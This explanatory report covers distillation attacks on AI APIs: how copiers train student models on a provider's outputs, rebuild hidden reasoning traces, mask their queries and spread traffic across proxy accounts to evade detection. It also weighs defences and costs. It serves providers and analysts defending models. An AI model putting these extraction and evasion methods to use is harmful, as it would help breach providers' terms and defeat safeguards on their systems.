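# Protecting public AI APIs against distillation, and what it means for open and low-cost models

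## What distillation through an API is

Distillation means training one machine-learning model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers use it mostly to get a small, cheap model that can do much of what a large, expensive one can do. The teacher and the student can belong to different companies. Most of the strongest language models run on their makers' servers, and customers reach them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a program send requests and receive answers. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, stay with the provider, but a customer who saves enough answers can train another model on them. Providers' terms of service usually forbid this, at least where the new model would compete with theirs. This report calls a customer who does it anyway a copier.

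### What comes back from a request

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. Given the request x and the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and starts again. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, use the prompt "The capital of France is": the first pick is "Paris" and the second is a full stop. The probability of a whole answer y is the product of the probabilities of its tokens,

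p(y | x) = Π_t p(y_t | x, y_<t)

where y_t is the token at position t and y_<t stands for all the tokens before it.

Every API of this kind returns the text the model generates, and some also return token probabilities. OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for the company's main API, lists log probabilities (the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to its tokens) as an optional output. Customers could once also request up to five of the most likely tokens at each position, according to OpenAI's *Using logprobs* (2023). Access to this data seems to be shrinking. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a developer reports that the GPT-5.4 models return an error when asked for the alternative tokens. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, rejects requests for any log probabilities on its deepseek-reasoner model.

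Many current models also write a reasoning trace, the step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. DeepSeek's API returns the full trace in a field beside the answer, as the samples in DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* show. OpenAI and Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, withhold it. In a sample bill in OpenAI's *Reasoning models*, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens are reasoning, so the customer pays for all 1,186 but can read only 162. OpenAI provides a summary of the trace on request. Anthropic also offers a summary, written by a separate model, but its recent models send no reasoning text by default, according to Anthropic's *Thinking*. Anthropic sends the full trace only in encrypted form, which the customer returns with the next request.

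### Learning from probabilities

Classical distillation trains a student model on the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) observed in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* that the probabilities of wrong answers carry information. A network that recognises a BMW gives "garbage truck" a very low probability and "carrot" a far lower one. The ratio between the two gives the student information about BMWs that the label alone does not.

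Numbers that close to zero hardly affect training, so Hinton and colleagues softened them. A network first computes a score z_k for each possible class k, called a logit, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(k | x) = exp(z_k / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

The temperature τ is normally 1, and a higher value flattens the distribution. Fang and colleagues give the example of a teacher that assigns a picture probabilities of 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. If those are the values at τ = 1, they become roughly 0.50, 0.27, 0.15 and 0.08 at τ = 2. The order is the same, but the student gets a stronger signal that this cat looks like a fox.

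With p_T for the teacher, p_S for the student and y for the correct label, the student minimises a weighted sum:

L = −α τ² Σ_k p_T(k | x) log p_S(k | x) − (1 − α) log p_S(y | x)

The first term pulls the student's softened probabilities towards the teacher's, using the same τ for both. The second is ordinary training on the correct label at τ = 1. Hinton and colleagues generally got the best results when the second term had a considerably lower weight. The factor τ² compensates for softening, which multiplies the first term's gradients by about 1/τ².

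Their test on handwritten digits shows how much a small network can learn this way. A large network made 67 errors on the test set, and a smaller one, trained normally, made 146. The smaller network made 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's probabilities at a temperature of 20. They then removed every 3 from the smaller network's training examples. After they corrected one parameter, which had made the network too unlikely to answer "3", it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test set. It had learned the shape only from the probabilities that the large network gave to "3" on pictures of other digits.

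For a language model, the first term applies at every token position, and each time the student's trainer needs the teacher's probability for every token in the vocabulary. A closed API returns at most a handful of these probabilities per position. *StatLLaMA* (2026), which describes a language model for statistics, gives this as the reason for using the more practical alternative, which needs only text.

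### Learning from text

In the text-only form the developer sends prompts to the API, stores the answers and fine-tunes the student (continues its training) to reproduce them. The loss for one stored answer is

L = −Σ_t log p_S(y_t | x, y_<t)

A training record can be as plain as this one:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt (x) | What is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30? |
| Reasoning, if the API returns it | 84 = 2 × 30 + 24. 30 = 1 × 24 + 6. 24 = 4 × 6, nothing left over. |
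| Answer | The greatest common divisor is 6. |

The reasoning and the answer together form y. At each position, the student receives the prompt and the teacher's text up to that point, and the loss depends on the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. A probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a probability of 0.01 adds 4.6. Training adjusts the student's parameters slightly to reduce the sum, and repeats this over many records. Developers use the same formula to train models on examples written by people.

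It may seem odd that bare text can stand in for the full probabilities. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, worked out the connection for translation models. Ideally the student would match the teacher's distribution over complete outputs, with the loss

L = −Σ_y p_T(y | x) log p_S(y | x)

where the sum runs over every possible output. Nobody can compute that sum, because the number of outputs grows exponentially with their length. Kim and Rush replaced the teacher's distribution with a single output ŷ, the best that a search through the likeliest candidates could find. The sum then collapses to −log p_S(ŷ | x), which is the fine-tuning loss above. The approximation looks crude. In their German–English data that one output held on average 1.3% of the teacher's probability. It worked all the same: on English to German, a student with two layers of 500 units roughly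 matched a teacher with four layers of 1,000, and training on whole outputs beat matching the probabilities word by word.

They also pointed to a second approximation, which is the one that matters for an API. If the teacher samples its outputs from its own distribution, the average of −log p_S(y | x) over those samples equals the full sum. An API that samples its answers supplies such samples. A copier who collects enough of them therefore minimises, on average, the same quantity as someone who has all the probabilities of the distribution the API samples from. Hiding the probabilities makes each query less informative, but a copier can still learn the distribution from the text.

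In text-only distillation, the student trains by continuing the teacher's text, but in use it must continue its own. Fang and colleagues describe how early mistakes then lead to later ones.

Reasoning traces make the records more valuable. The middle row of the table gives the student a chain of small steps, each fairly easy to predict from the last, so it doesn't have to get from the question to 6 in one step. Fang and colleagues write the loss for such records as a weighted sum of a trace term and an answer term. Their prominent example is DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose outputs, including intermediate steps, were used to train substantially smaller models. They add that traces can be wordy or idiosyncratic, and that a student that imitates them too closely may learn the style more than the reasoning.

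### Using a teacher without imitating it

A copier can also use a teacher without imitating it. The most important of these uses are in reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model tries many answers and receives a reward for the good ones. RL needs problems to try and a way to score the attempts, and a strong model can supply both. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) alleges that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against rubrics, which made Claude the reward model, the component that scores the answers. It also describes copiers who use a teacher to generate tens of thousands of distinct tasks for RL.

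A teacher can also clean data by throwing out bad examples, correcting labels or rewriting passages that the developer does not want the student to learn from. Anthropic also alleges that DeepSeek did something similar by having Claude write censorship-safe alternatives to politically sensitive questions, probably as training material. These uses overlap, since answers collected for fine-tuning can also help train a reward model, as *StatLLaMA* notes.

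These uses complicate the provider's defence. When Claude grades an answer, the API may return little more than a number. The student writes its own attempts and copies no text from the teacher, so a measure that relies on the wording of answers or on hiding the reasoning trace would probably do little to prevent this kind of distillation.

### Permitted and unauthorised distillation

Distillation uses the same computation whether or not the teacher's owner agrees to it. Much of it is uncontroversial. In the same post where it accuses its rivals, Anthropic calls distillation a widely used and legitimate method and notes that leading labs routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper versions for their customers.

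A developer can also use somebody else's teacher with permission, usually an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and train further. Whoever runs it can read every probability and the whole reasoning trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains that the company's open-weight gpt-oss models expose their raw reasoning, while its hosted models do not. Whether a developer may use an open-weight model as a teacher depends on its licence. Meta's licence for Llama 2 forbade using the model's outputs to improve other language models, while its licence for Llama 3.1 allowed it on certain conditions. API providers can also give permission. DeepSeek told customers in its guide to deepseek-reasoner that they could "view, display, and distill" the reasoning the model returned.

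Unauthorised distillation is distillation that the provider's terms forbid. Accusers prefer to call it "illicit" or "adversarial", which suggests that the legal question is settled, when often the only arguable claim is breach of contract. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports on a joint advisory in which the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI accept that distillation itself is a legitimate and useful research technique, but accuse Chinese companies of abusing it on an industrial scale.

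In *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, Tian Feng, a former dean of the research institute of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, also responded to the accusations by telling Chen and Zhang (2026) that the whole industry uses distillation. He said the accusations reflect anxiety about losing technological dominance. The technique is indeed common, but that does not answer the charge, which is about access: who opened the accounts, under what names, and what they had agreed to.

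### From prediction APIs to the accusations of 2026

Concern about copying models through an API predates chatbots. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) studied cloud services that charged per query for predictions from small models. In the attack, which the paper called model extraction, the attacker queries a model and uses the replies to build a near-identical one. Where the service returned a confidence value with each prediction, basic algebra could be enough to do this. A logistic regression on d input features has d + 1 unknown parameters, and each confidence value gives one equation in them, so d + 1 queries are usually enough to solve for them all. Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on their own models. They copied one from Amazon's service with 650 queries in 70 seconds, and a decision tree from a service called BigML with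 4,013 queries. Both copies agreed with the originals on every input tested.

When the API returned only the predicted label, which is the obvious defence, the attacks still produced copies that agreed with the originals on more than 99% of inputs, but they needed up to 100 times as many queries. Distilling a large language model does not require as exact a copy, since the copier wants the teacher's abilities and not its exact parameters.

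Distillation of language models first spread openly. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford released Alpaca, a version of Meta's LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers generated with one of OpenAI's GPT models. Many similar projects followed. But ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models that year and accepted slower progress as a result, according to Stan (2026), in *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*.

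Reasoning models gave API providers another output to protect, the reasoning trace. When OpenAI introduced o1 in September 2024, it hid the raw trace and cited competitive advantage as one reason. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on the reasoning, and objected that developers could no longer see how the model had handled their prompts. Anthropic later began to restrict its traces too. According to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

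In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, with open weights, visible reasoning and results close to those of OpenAI's o1. Within days OpenAI said it had seen evidence that DeepSeek had distilled its models, but did not publish it. DeepSeek later denied that R1 had learned from reasoning examples generated by OpenAI's models, but conceded that the web pages in its training data would have included some AI-written text.

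The accusations became formal and frequent in 2026. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had run the largest campaign against Claude so far, as Constantin reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when Chen and Zhang published their article the next day. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

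## Deciding what counts as protection

When Anthropic and OpenAI made their accusations in 2026, their terms already forbade this kind of distillation and their APIs already withheld the raw reasoning traces. By the companies' own account, neither measure stopped the copiers. It is tempting to conclude that nothing can, and there is a simple argument for that view:

1. A useful answer contains information that a student model can learn from.
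2. Enough answers let a student approximate the teacher's behaviour.
3. A request from a copier looks just like a request from a customer.
4. An API that serves customers therefore serves copiers too, and sooner or later someone will distil every public API.

The argument is hard to fault for a single answer, but it is much weaker for the hundreds of thousands or millions of answers used in a copying campaign.

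### A single answer

*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a mathematical proof. A researcher asks a model to prove a theorem because she needs the proof for her work. A copier asks for the same proof to make another model better at proving theorems. The two requests can match word for word, and both people want every step. If the provider leaves some steps out, the researcher has to fill the gaps herself and may well move to a competitor whose model gives the whole proof.

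Some useful answers teach a student model less than a proof does. Reformatting a customer's table is useful, but a student that can already reformat tables learns almost nothing from the result. Copiers also want some things that most customers don't need. A customer who asks for the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30 needs the 6, while a copier would also like the reasoning trace, so withholding the trace hurts the copier more. Withholding it may protect the model only slightly, though. Javaheri and colleagues rebuilt approximate traces from the summaries and answers that commercial APIs return. After RL, students trained on the rebuilt traces did about as well as students trained on the full ones. Those students were small and the tasks were all mathematical, so the result may not hold for the largest models.

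Providers can rarely identify a copier from the wording of a request. The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes that each common method of copying also has benign uses. Even an obvious request for training data may come from someone the provider doesn't want to stop. Toner (2026) told the US Senate Judiciary Committee that outside researchers, including academics, commonly distil from the major companies' models, and that most people see this as legitimate. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI thinks most start-ups and smaller research groups have very likely distilled Claude, GPT or Gemini models to some degree (*The distillation panic*, Interconnects). Even if a provider knew every customer's intentions, it would still have to decide which distillation to tolerate.

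Providers can refuse to answer questions on a whole subject. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 declined cybersecurity questions, and Javaheri and colleagues cite a report by the company that this stopped a rival's attempt to copy the model's skills in that area. The argument still applies here, because honest security researchers lose the same answers. Refusing a subject makes sense only if the provider would rather answer nobody's questions about it.

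### Enough answers

Ozer and Yun (2026) write in *Lecture 19*, notes from an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning, that copying a learnable model is inevitable given unlimited queries. They therefore focus on efficiency, and count an attack as model stealing only if the copy's error is about as low as the original's and the attacker needs far fewer queries than training from scratch would take.

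In the first example, a hidden line through the centre of a circle divides its points into two classes. A developer who receives labelled points at random needs on the order of 1/ε of them to locate the line to within an angle of ε, because few of the points fall close to it. An attacker who can choose the points does a binary search. Each query halves the arc in which the line can lie, so the number of queries grows only with log(1/ε). For an error of 0.001 radians, the developer needs roughly a thousand random points, while the attacker needs roughly twelve chosen ones.

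Altering the answers of a simple yes-or-no classifier does little to protect it. *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction* (2018) treats any defence that alters the answers as a source of random errors. It gives an attack that works despite these errors and proves that they increase the number of queries needed by only a logarithmic factor.

Some models are impossible to copy efficiently. Ozer and Yun point out that a neural network with few layers can compute a pseudorandom function, whose outputs no efficient attacker can tell from coin flips. This is little help to a company that sells a language model, because its customers pay for answers that contain patterns, and a student model can learn those patterns.

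If unlimited answers make copying inevitable, a provider can try to limit them. *OML* (2024), which proposes a way to distribute models while their owners keep control, includes a proof that no such scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited queries. To resist copying, the owner has to keep the number of answers N below a cap:

N < c (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

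Here d measures the model's complexity, ε is the copy's error, δ is a failure probability and c is a constant. An owner who wants to keep any copy's error above 0.2 instead of 0.1 can release only a quarter as many answers.

The formula is of little use for setting an actual limit on a language model, because nobody knows the right value of d and a copier usually starts from a pretrained model that already has many of the teacher's abilities. DSHR's Blog (2026) suggests that a student needs fewer exchanges the closer it already is to the teacher. It compares the 13 million exchanges with Claude attributed to MiniMax and the 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek. The comparison is loose, since the two companies may have wanted different things from Claude.

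Copiers want the teacher model's abilities rather than an exact replica, so they need accuracy (doing the task well) but not fidelity (matching the original's answers), a distinction made in *High-Fidelity Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019). Often they need accuracy in only one area, such as coding. The topics covered by the answers they collect therefore matter as much as the number of answers, since a million answers about cooking will not do much for a student model's programming.

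### Hiding among ordinary queries

Although a provider sees every query, two results in theoretical computer science limit how well it can recognise copiers by the pattern of what they ask, at least for simple models.

The older one comes from Canetti and Karchmer's *Covert Learning* (2021). They imagine a biologist whose experiments are visible to everyone in the lab, and ask whether she can choose them so that only she learns anything from them. A copier whose queries are monitored by the provider has a similar problem. Their solution is to mask the queries. This is easiest to follow for a parity function, which has a secret set of positions in its input and outputs whether the number of 1s in those positions is odd.

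Suppose the inputs have four bits and the secret set contains the first and third positions. The learner wants to know whether the first position is in the set, but querying 1000 directly would reveal that to an observer. She first queries two random inputs, 0110 and 1011, and gets the answers 1 and 0. She then adds both inputs to 1000, position by position with 1 + 1 = 0, and queries the result, 0101. The observer sees three strings that look random. The answer to the third query is 0. For a parity function, the answer to a sum of inputs is the sum of their answers, so she can subtract the first two answers from the third. This gives 1 as the answer to 1000, which means the first position is in the set.

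Anyone could work out what she did with only four bits. With hundreds of bits and many random inputs to combine, she also flips a few bits of each mask at random. This spoils some of the answers, so she combines many of them to compensate. To unmask her queries, an observer now has to solve Learning Parity with Noise, a problem that cryptographers assume no efficient algorithm can solve. Under that assumption, Canetti and Karchmer prove that an efficient observer learns nothing beyond what random examples would reveal. They extend the method to polynomial-size decision trees under the stronger assumption that even subexponential-time algorithms can't solve the problem.

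In *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*, Karchmer (2023) used this to prove a limit on defences that try to detect copying from a client's queries. Such a defence is complete if ordinary customers can use the model freely, and sound if it catches copiers before they can reverse-engineer the model. Under the same stronger assumption, no efficient defence that meets a basic form of completeness is also sound for models that a polynomial-size decision tree can compute. Roughly, the copier's masked queries look like those of a harmless customer, so a defence that lets the customer through must also let the copier through.

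Neither result covers language models. Masking works because the answer to a sum of inputs reveals something about the answers to its parts, and nobody can add two English prompts in that way. Random strings would also stand out among real requests. But someone copying a language model may not need to mask their queries, since a request for a proof looks ordinary. The impossibility result applies only to defences that inspect queries, so it does not rule out checks on a customer's identity or payment. It also doesn't account for price, so a copy that costs ten times as much still counts as a success for the attacker.

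The cryptographic assumption may not be necessary if a copier can use several servers. *Covert Quantum Learning* (2025) notes that earlier work on covert learning with multiple servers made no such assumption. Commercial APIs are slightly similar, because customers can often reach the same model through its maker and through several cloud companies, each of which sees only its own share of the traffic.

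### What a provider can still control

A provider can't tell a researcher from a copier by one request, but it can look at the total. A researcher may ask for a dozen proofs in a month, while a copier wants many thousands quickly, in every branch of mathematics where the student model is weak. *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), by CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours sanctions against copiers, sorts the evidence into four kinds: what the prompts ask for, who holds the account, where the traffic comes from and how the account behaves over time. The argument that researchers and copiers can send identical requests applies only to the first kind.

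Copiers try to obscure the other evidence. Proxy resellers send copying traffic through bought accounts and mix it with their other customers' everyday questions, but they cannot hide the prompts, because the model has to read them. Looking at many requests together also brings false alarms. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-Off for Stateful Defenses Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Hooda et al. studied defences against a different attack, a series of queries meant to find inputs that fool a model. They derived upper bounds on the detection rate and showed how it trades off against false positives. Javaheri and colleagues still expect more from checking batches of related requests than from altering single answers, though they think today's batch checks mostly find copiers after the copying has happened.

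Providers also choose who can use their APIs. In an analysis of whether ordinary outputs can be trade secrets, LawAI points out that anyone with an account can get them. A provider could instead sell its strongest model only to customers whose identity it has checked. That would keep out some copiers but also make the API less public.

### Four goals that a provider can measure

Asking whether an API is protected is therefore less useful than measuring the provider's progress towards each of four more modest goals.

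| Goal | What to measure |
|---|---|
| Raise the copier's cost | Total spending on a student of a given quality, with and without the defence |
| Delay the copy | Time from the teacher's release until a copier has such a student |
| Lower the copy's quality | The student's results for a given budget, after any further training the copier would do |
| Make copying provable | The share of real copies that a test identifies, and the share of innocent models that it wrongly flags |

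These measurements mean little without a description of the copier. In *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) propose specifying how many requests the copier can send, how many distinct prompts it has, and what the API accepts and returns. They found that doubling the number of requests largely undid the effect of one answer-altering defence at its milder settings. A claim that a defence "cuts the student's accuracy by 40%" is therefore incomplete. A better claim would be that a copier with 5,000 prompts, 20,000 requests and text-only access ends up with a student no better than the best open-weight model of the same size.

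Cost matters only in relation to the copier's other options. The main incentive to copy is to pay less than training from scratch would cost, according to Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, who also question the usual assumptions about how much a copier saves. Suppose copying now costs C, the same ability costs A by another route, and the ability is worth V to the copier. A defence that multiplies the cost by k stops a copier who cares only about money if

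kC > min(A, V)

Some of this cost is already visible. CNAS reports that CloseAI, a Chinese reseller, lists a "ban cost" among its operating expenses.

The delay from a rate limit depends heavily on how many accounts a copier controls. If a provider allows each account 100 requests a day, a copier with 1,000 accounts needs 130 days to collect 13 million answers. A copier with 20,000 accounts needs less than a week, and CNAS describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. A rate limit without a check on who opens accounts may delay a copier by only a few days.

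Defenses that lower a copy's quality often raise the cost of copying, because a copier can recover some of the quality by paying for more requests or more training. Proof of copying doesn't make copying any harder, and it deters only copiers who could be hurt by lawsuits, government action or lost customers. According to Interconnects, Chinese companies will probably carry on even if the United States introduces penalties.

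### An example: ten times the cost and four months' delay

Suppose a defence makes copying ten times as expensive and delays the copy by four months. The sums of money below are invented, but they show how much the effect depends on who is copying.

A small company spends $20,000 on answers to train a specialised model. The defence would raise that cost to $200,000. The company could instead distil from an open-weight model, with permission, for $30,000 and accept a slightly worse result. It stops copying, as it would have if the cost had only doubled to $40,000. The four months don't affect its decision. For the provider this is a modest success, because the company was probably never much of a threat.

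A large rival laboratory spends $2 million on answers. Its new model will earn $20 million a month for ten months, until something better replaces it. Producing equally good training data on its own would cost $60 million and take six months longer.

| The laboratory's choice | Months of sales | Income | Cost of the data | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy, no defence | 10 | $200 million | $2 million | $198 million |
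| Copy at ten times the cost | 10 | $200 million | $20 million | $180 million |
| Copy at ten times the cost, four months late | 6 | $120 million | $20 million | $100 million |
| Produce its own data | 4 | $80 million | $60 million | $20 million |

The laboratory still copies, but the defence leaves it $98 million worse off, and $80 million of that comes from the delay. For a competitor in a fast-moving market, a delay can matter far more than the price of the answers.

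A state-backed group that wants a model for cyberattacks may not care about either sum. In that case, the only protection is the four-month delay, and its value depends on what defenders do with the time, such as finding and fixing vulnerable software. The UK's AI Security Institute, quoted by DSHR's Blog, estimated that two leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the closed frontier in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. An extra four months would widen the gap to eight to eleven months, slightly more than in 2025. The real effect would probably be smaller, because open-weight developers also make progress of their own.

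The tenfold cost may also apply to only one copier. If the laboratory releases its student model with open weights, other developers can distil from it, as CNAS notes. The small company then gets much of what it wanted, four months late, without paying the higher price.

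## Estimating what a copier gains and pays

The example above used invented sums of money. Before paying for a defence, a provider needs its own rough estimates of how much a student model improves by training on the provider's answers, what the copier pays for those answers, and how well the copier would do without them. If the copier gains little, or could get the same gain elsewhere, an expensive defence is a waste.

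### What copies of ChatGPT learned

In early 2023, several groups reported that low-cost imitations had nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this claim in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by fine-tuning models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on up to 150 million tokens of imitation data, much of it ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online.

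At first the copies looked good. Crowd workers compared them blind with ChatGPT and rated about 70% of their answers as equal or better. Standard benchmarks told a different story. On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge on which ChatGPT scored 31, training on a broad mix of conversations made the models worse:

| Starting model | Before training | After broad conversations | After 6,000 factual questions and answers |
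|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 17 | 10 | 22 |
| LLaMA 13B | 20 | 15 | 27 |

The copies had mostly learned ChatGPT's writing style. When ChatGPT answered a prompt with a list, the original LLaMA also used a list 13% of the time. The most heavily trained copy did so 81% of the time, close to the 83% for ChatGPT when given the same prompt again. One copy explained a machine-learning algorithm with the same confident structure as ChatGPT, but its explanation was completely wrong.

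Copying one narrow skill worked much better. The last column shows models trained on questions and answers that ChatGPT generated in the style of the test, where the larger copy closed nearly two thirds of the gap. A provider should therefore estimate the threat for each skill separately, since a copier that fails to reproduce the whole model may still get the skill it wants.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use what it already has. More imitation data did little to improve benchmark scores, while larger base models raised them steadily. They also warned that a group whose base model was as good as a rival's could easily mimic the rival's product. Few copiers had such a model in 2023. The companies accused in 2026 train large base models of their own, which makes the paper's title less reassuring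 now.

### What reasoning traces changed

Two years later, Guo, Yang and colleagues at DeepSeek (2025) compared distillation with reinforcement learning (RL) in *DeepSeek-R1*. They trained one copy of the open-weight base model Qwen2.5-32B by RL for more than 10,000 steps on mathematics, code and science problems. They fine-tuned another copy, without RL, on 800,000 samples generated with R1.

| Test | RL only | Distilled from R1 |
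|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0 | 72.6 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6 | 94.3 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0 | 62.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2 | 57.2 |

R1 scored 79.8 on AIME, and a much smaller student came within about seven points of that score just by imitating text. Even a student with 1.5 billion parameters scored 28.9, compared with 9.3 for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

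The main difference from 2023 is probably that the training text now included the reasoning behind the answers. A student model can learn one fact and a tone of voice from a polished answer about a historical figure, whereas a reasoning trace contains attempts, checks and corrections that it can learn to use on new problems. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem on a set of 2024 mathematics contests. But base models had also improved greatly in those two years, and nobody has cleanly separated the two effects.

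In one respect, the comparison makes copying a closed API look easier than it is. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, so it had the full reasoning traces and could choose which samples to keep. Someone who copies a closed API gets only summaries or final answers and has to reconstruct the traces.

### When a teacher helps

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured when a teacher is worth having. They trained students and teachers with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens, and fitted a formula for the student's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. With some of its terms gathered into one function g, the formula is

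L_S = L_T + g(L_T, L̃_S) × (A / N_S^α + B / D_S^β)^γ

L_T is the teacher's loss, N_S is the student's number of parameters, and D_S is the number of tokens it trains on. A, B, α, β and γ are fitted constants. The last factor shrinks as the student gets bigger or trains on more tokens. L̃_S is the loss the student would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens, and g grows as the teacher's loss falls further below L̃_S. A better teacher therefore lowers the first term but raises g, and past a certain point, improving the teacher makes the student worse, an effect known as the capacity gap.

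Distillation beat ordinary training only when the student's training budget was below a threshold, which rises with the student's size, and the teacher already existed or had other uses. A copier always meets the second condition because the provider has already paid to train the teacher.

These results don't transfer directly to an API. Busbridge and colleagues trained students from scratch on the teacher's full probabilities, whereas a copier usually fine-tunes a pretrained model on sampled text. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) also limits the laws to pretraining. A provider therefore can't use the formula to predict how much ten million coding sessions would improve a rival's model. The formula does give a reason to doubt that the strongest teacher always produces the best student. Nathan Lambert likewise writes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation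 really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that researchers have often seen a teacher's outputs unexpectedly make a student worse.

### Measuring the gain directly

A provider can run the experiment itself, since it has the answers a copier would collect. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a blogger's account of the company's report, Anthropic did this by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its production traffic. It then measured the effect on agentic tasks, which take many steps and use tools, in coding, offensive cybersecurity and biology.

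Anthropic counts an attack as successful if the copier collects roughly 10,000 transcripts or more and they bring a real improvement on those tests. When Anthropic applied defences that shorten the visible reasoning, the student models gained clearly less in coding and cybersecurity, while the results in biology were mixed. The drop implies that the base models had learned something useful from undefended transcripts in the first two areas.

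Price alone won't stop a small campaign aimed at one skill. If a copier collects 10,000 transcripts of 50,000 output tokens each, and the provider charges $25 per million output tokens, the whole collection costs $12,500.

A comparison with the base model alone can still exaggerate the threat, because a copier has other teachers. A better experiment is to train one copy of the base model on the provider's transcripts and another on transcripts from the best open-weight model. Suppose the base model scores 40 on a coding test, the copy trained on the open-weight model's transcripts scores 55, and the copy trained on the provider's scores 60. Access to the API is then worth 5 points to the copier, not 20. The provider should repeat the comparison after RL, which may widen the difference or erase it.

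### The API bill

If a copier makes E requests, each with T_in input tokens and T_out output tokens, at prices p_in and p_out per million tokens, the bill is

E × (T_in × p_in + T_out × p_out) / 1,000,000

Take a very large campaign of 151 million exchanges, with an assumed 4,000 output tokens each and an assumed price of $25 per million. The copier receives 604 billion tokens for about $15.1 million, leaving input tokens aside. Each of the other rows changes one assumption:

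| Assumption | Output tokens | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| 151 million exchanges, 4,000 tokens each, $25 per million | 604 billion | $15.1 million |
| 1,000 output tokens per exchange | 151 billion | $3.8 million |
| 10,000 output tokens per exchange | 1.51 trillion | $37.8 million |
| 25,000 output tokens per exchange | 3.78 trillion | $94.4 million |
| $10 per million output tokens | 604 billion | $6.0 million |
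| 20,000 input tokens per exchange as well, at $5 per million | 604 billion | $30.2 million |
| 28.8 million exchanges | 115 billion | $2.9 million |
| 150,000 exchanges | 0.6 billion | $15,000 |

The range of 10,000 to 25,000 tokens comes from Lambert, who used it for the campaigns alleged in February 2026. The two smallest campaigns match the numbers of exchanges that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba and DeepSeek, as listed in *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the US think tank SCSP. Input matters most for coding agents, which typically resend the earlier conversation at every step.

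Copiers may well pay less than the list price of the best model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers misuse cases from December 2025 to August 2026, and all but one involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models. The exception was a distillation case involving its Fable or Mythos-class models. Chinese companies also save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers, according to a joint NSA, CISA and FBI advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns…* (2026).

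But hidden reasoning raises the copier's cost. In OpenAI's sample bill, the customer could read only 162 of 1,186 output tokens. At that ratio, 4,000 billed tokens include about 550 readable ones, so a price of $25 per million billed tokens works out to roughly $183 per million tokens that a student model can train on.

### What the bill replaces

How the $15.1 million bill compares with the cost of training a frontier model depends heavily on the model, and companies rarely publish these costs. The bill would be 3% of the cost of a $500 million training run, but it is 2.7 times the $5.6 million DeepSeek quoted for training V3, the model on which it built R1.

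Training on the purchased text would add little to the copier's costs. Its 604 billion tokens equal about 4% of the 14.8 trillion that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. At V3's cost per token, one pass through the text would cost around $230,000.

Both comparisons with a full training run are misleading, though, because the copier still has to build a base model and run its own RL. The copied answers mostly replace other training data. *Distillation Ain't What It Used To Be* (2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, compares these answers to the worked solutions that American laboratories buy from human experts through companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor. The author argues that Chinese laboratories could hire experts too, but that using a model is vastly cheaper and less trouble.

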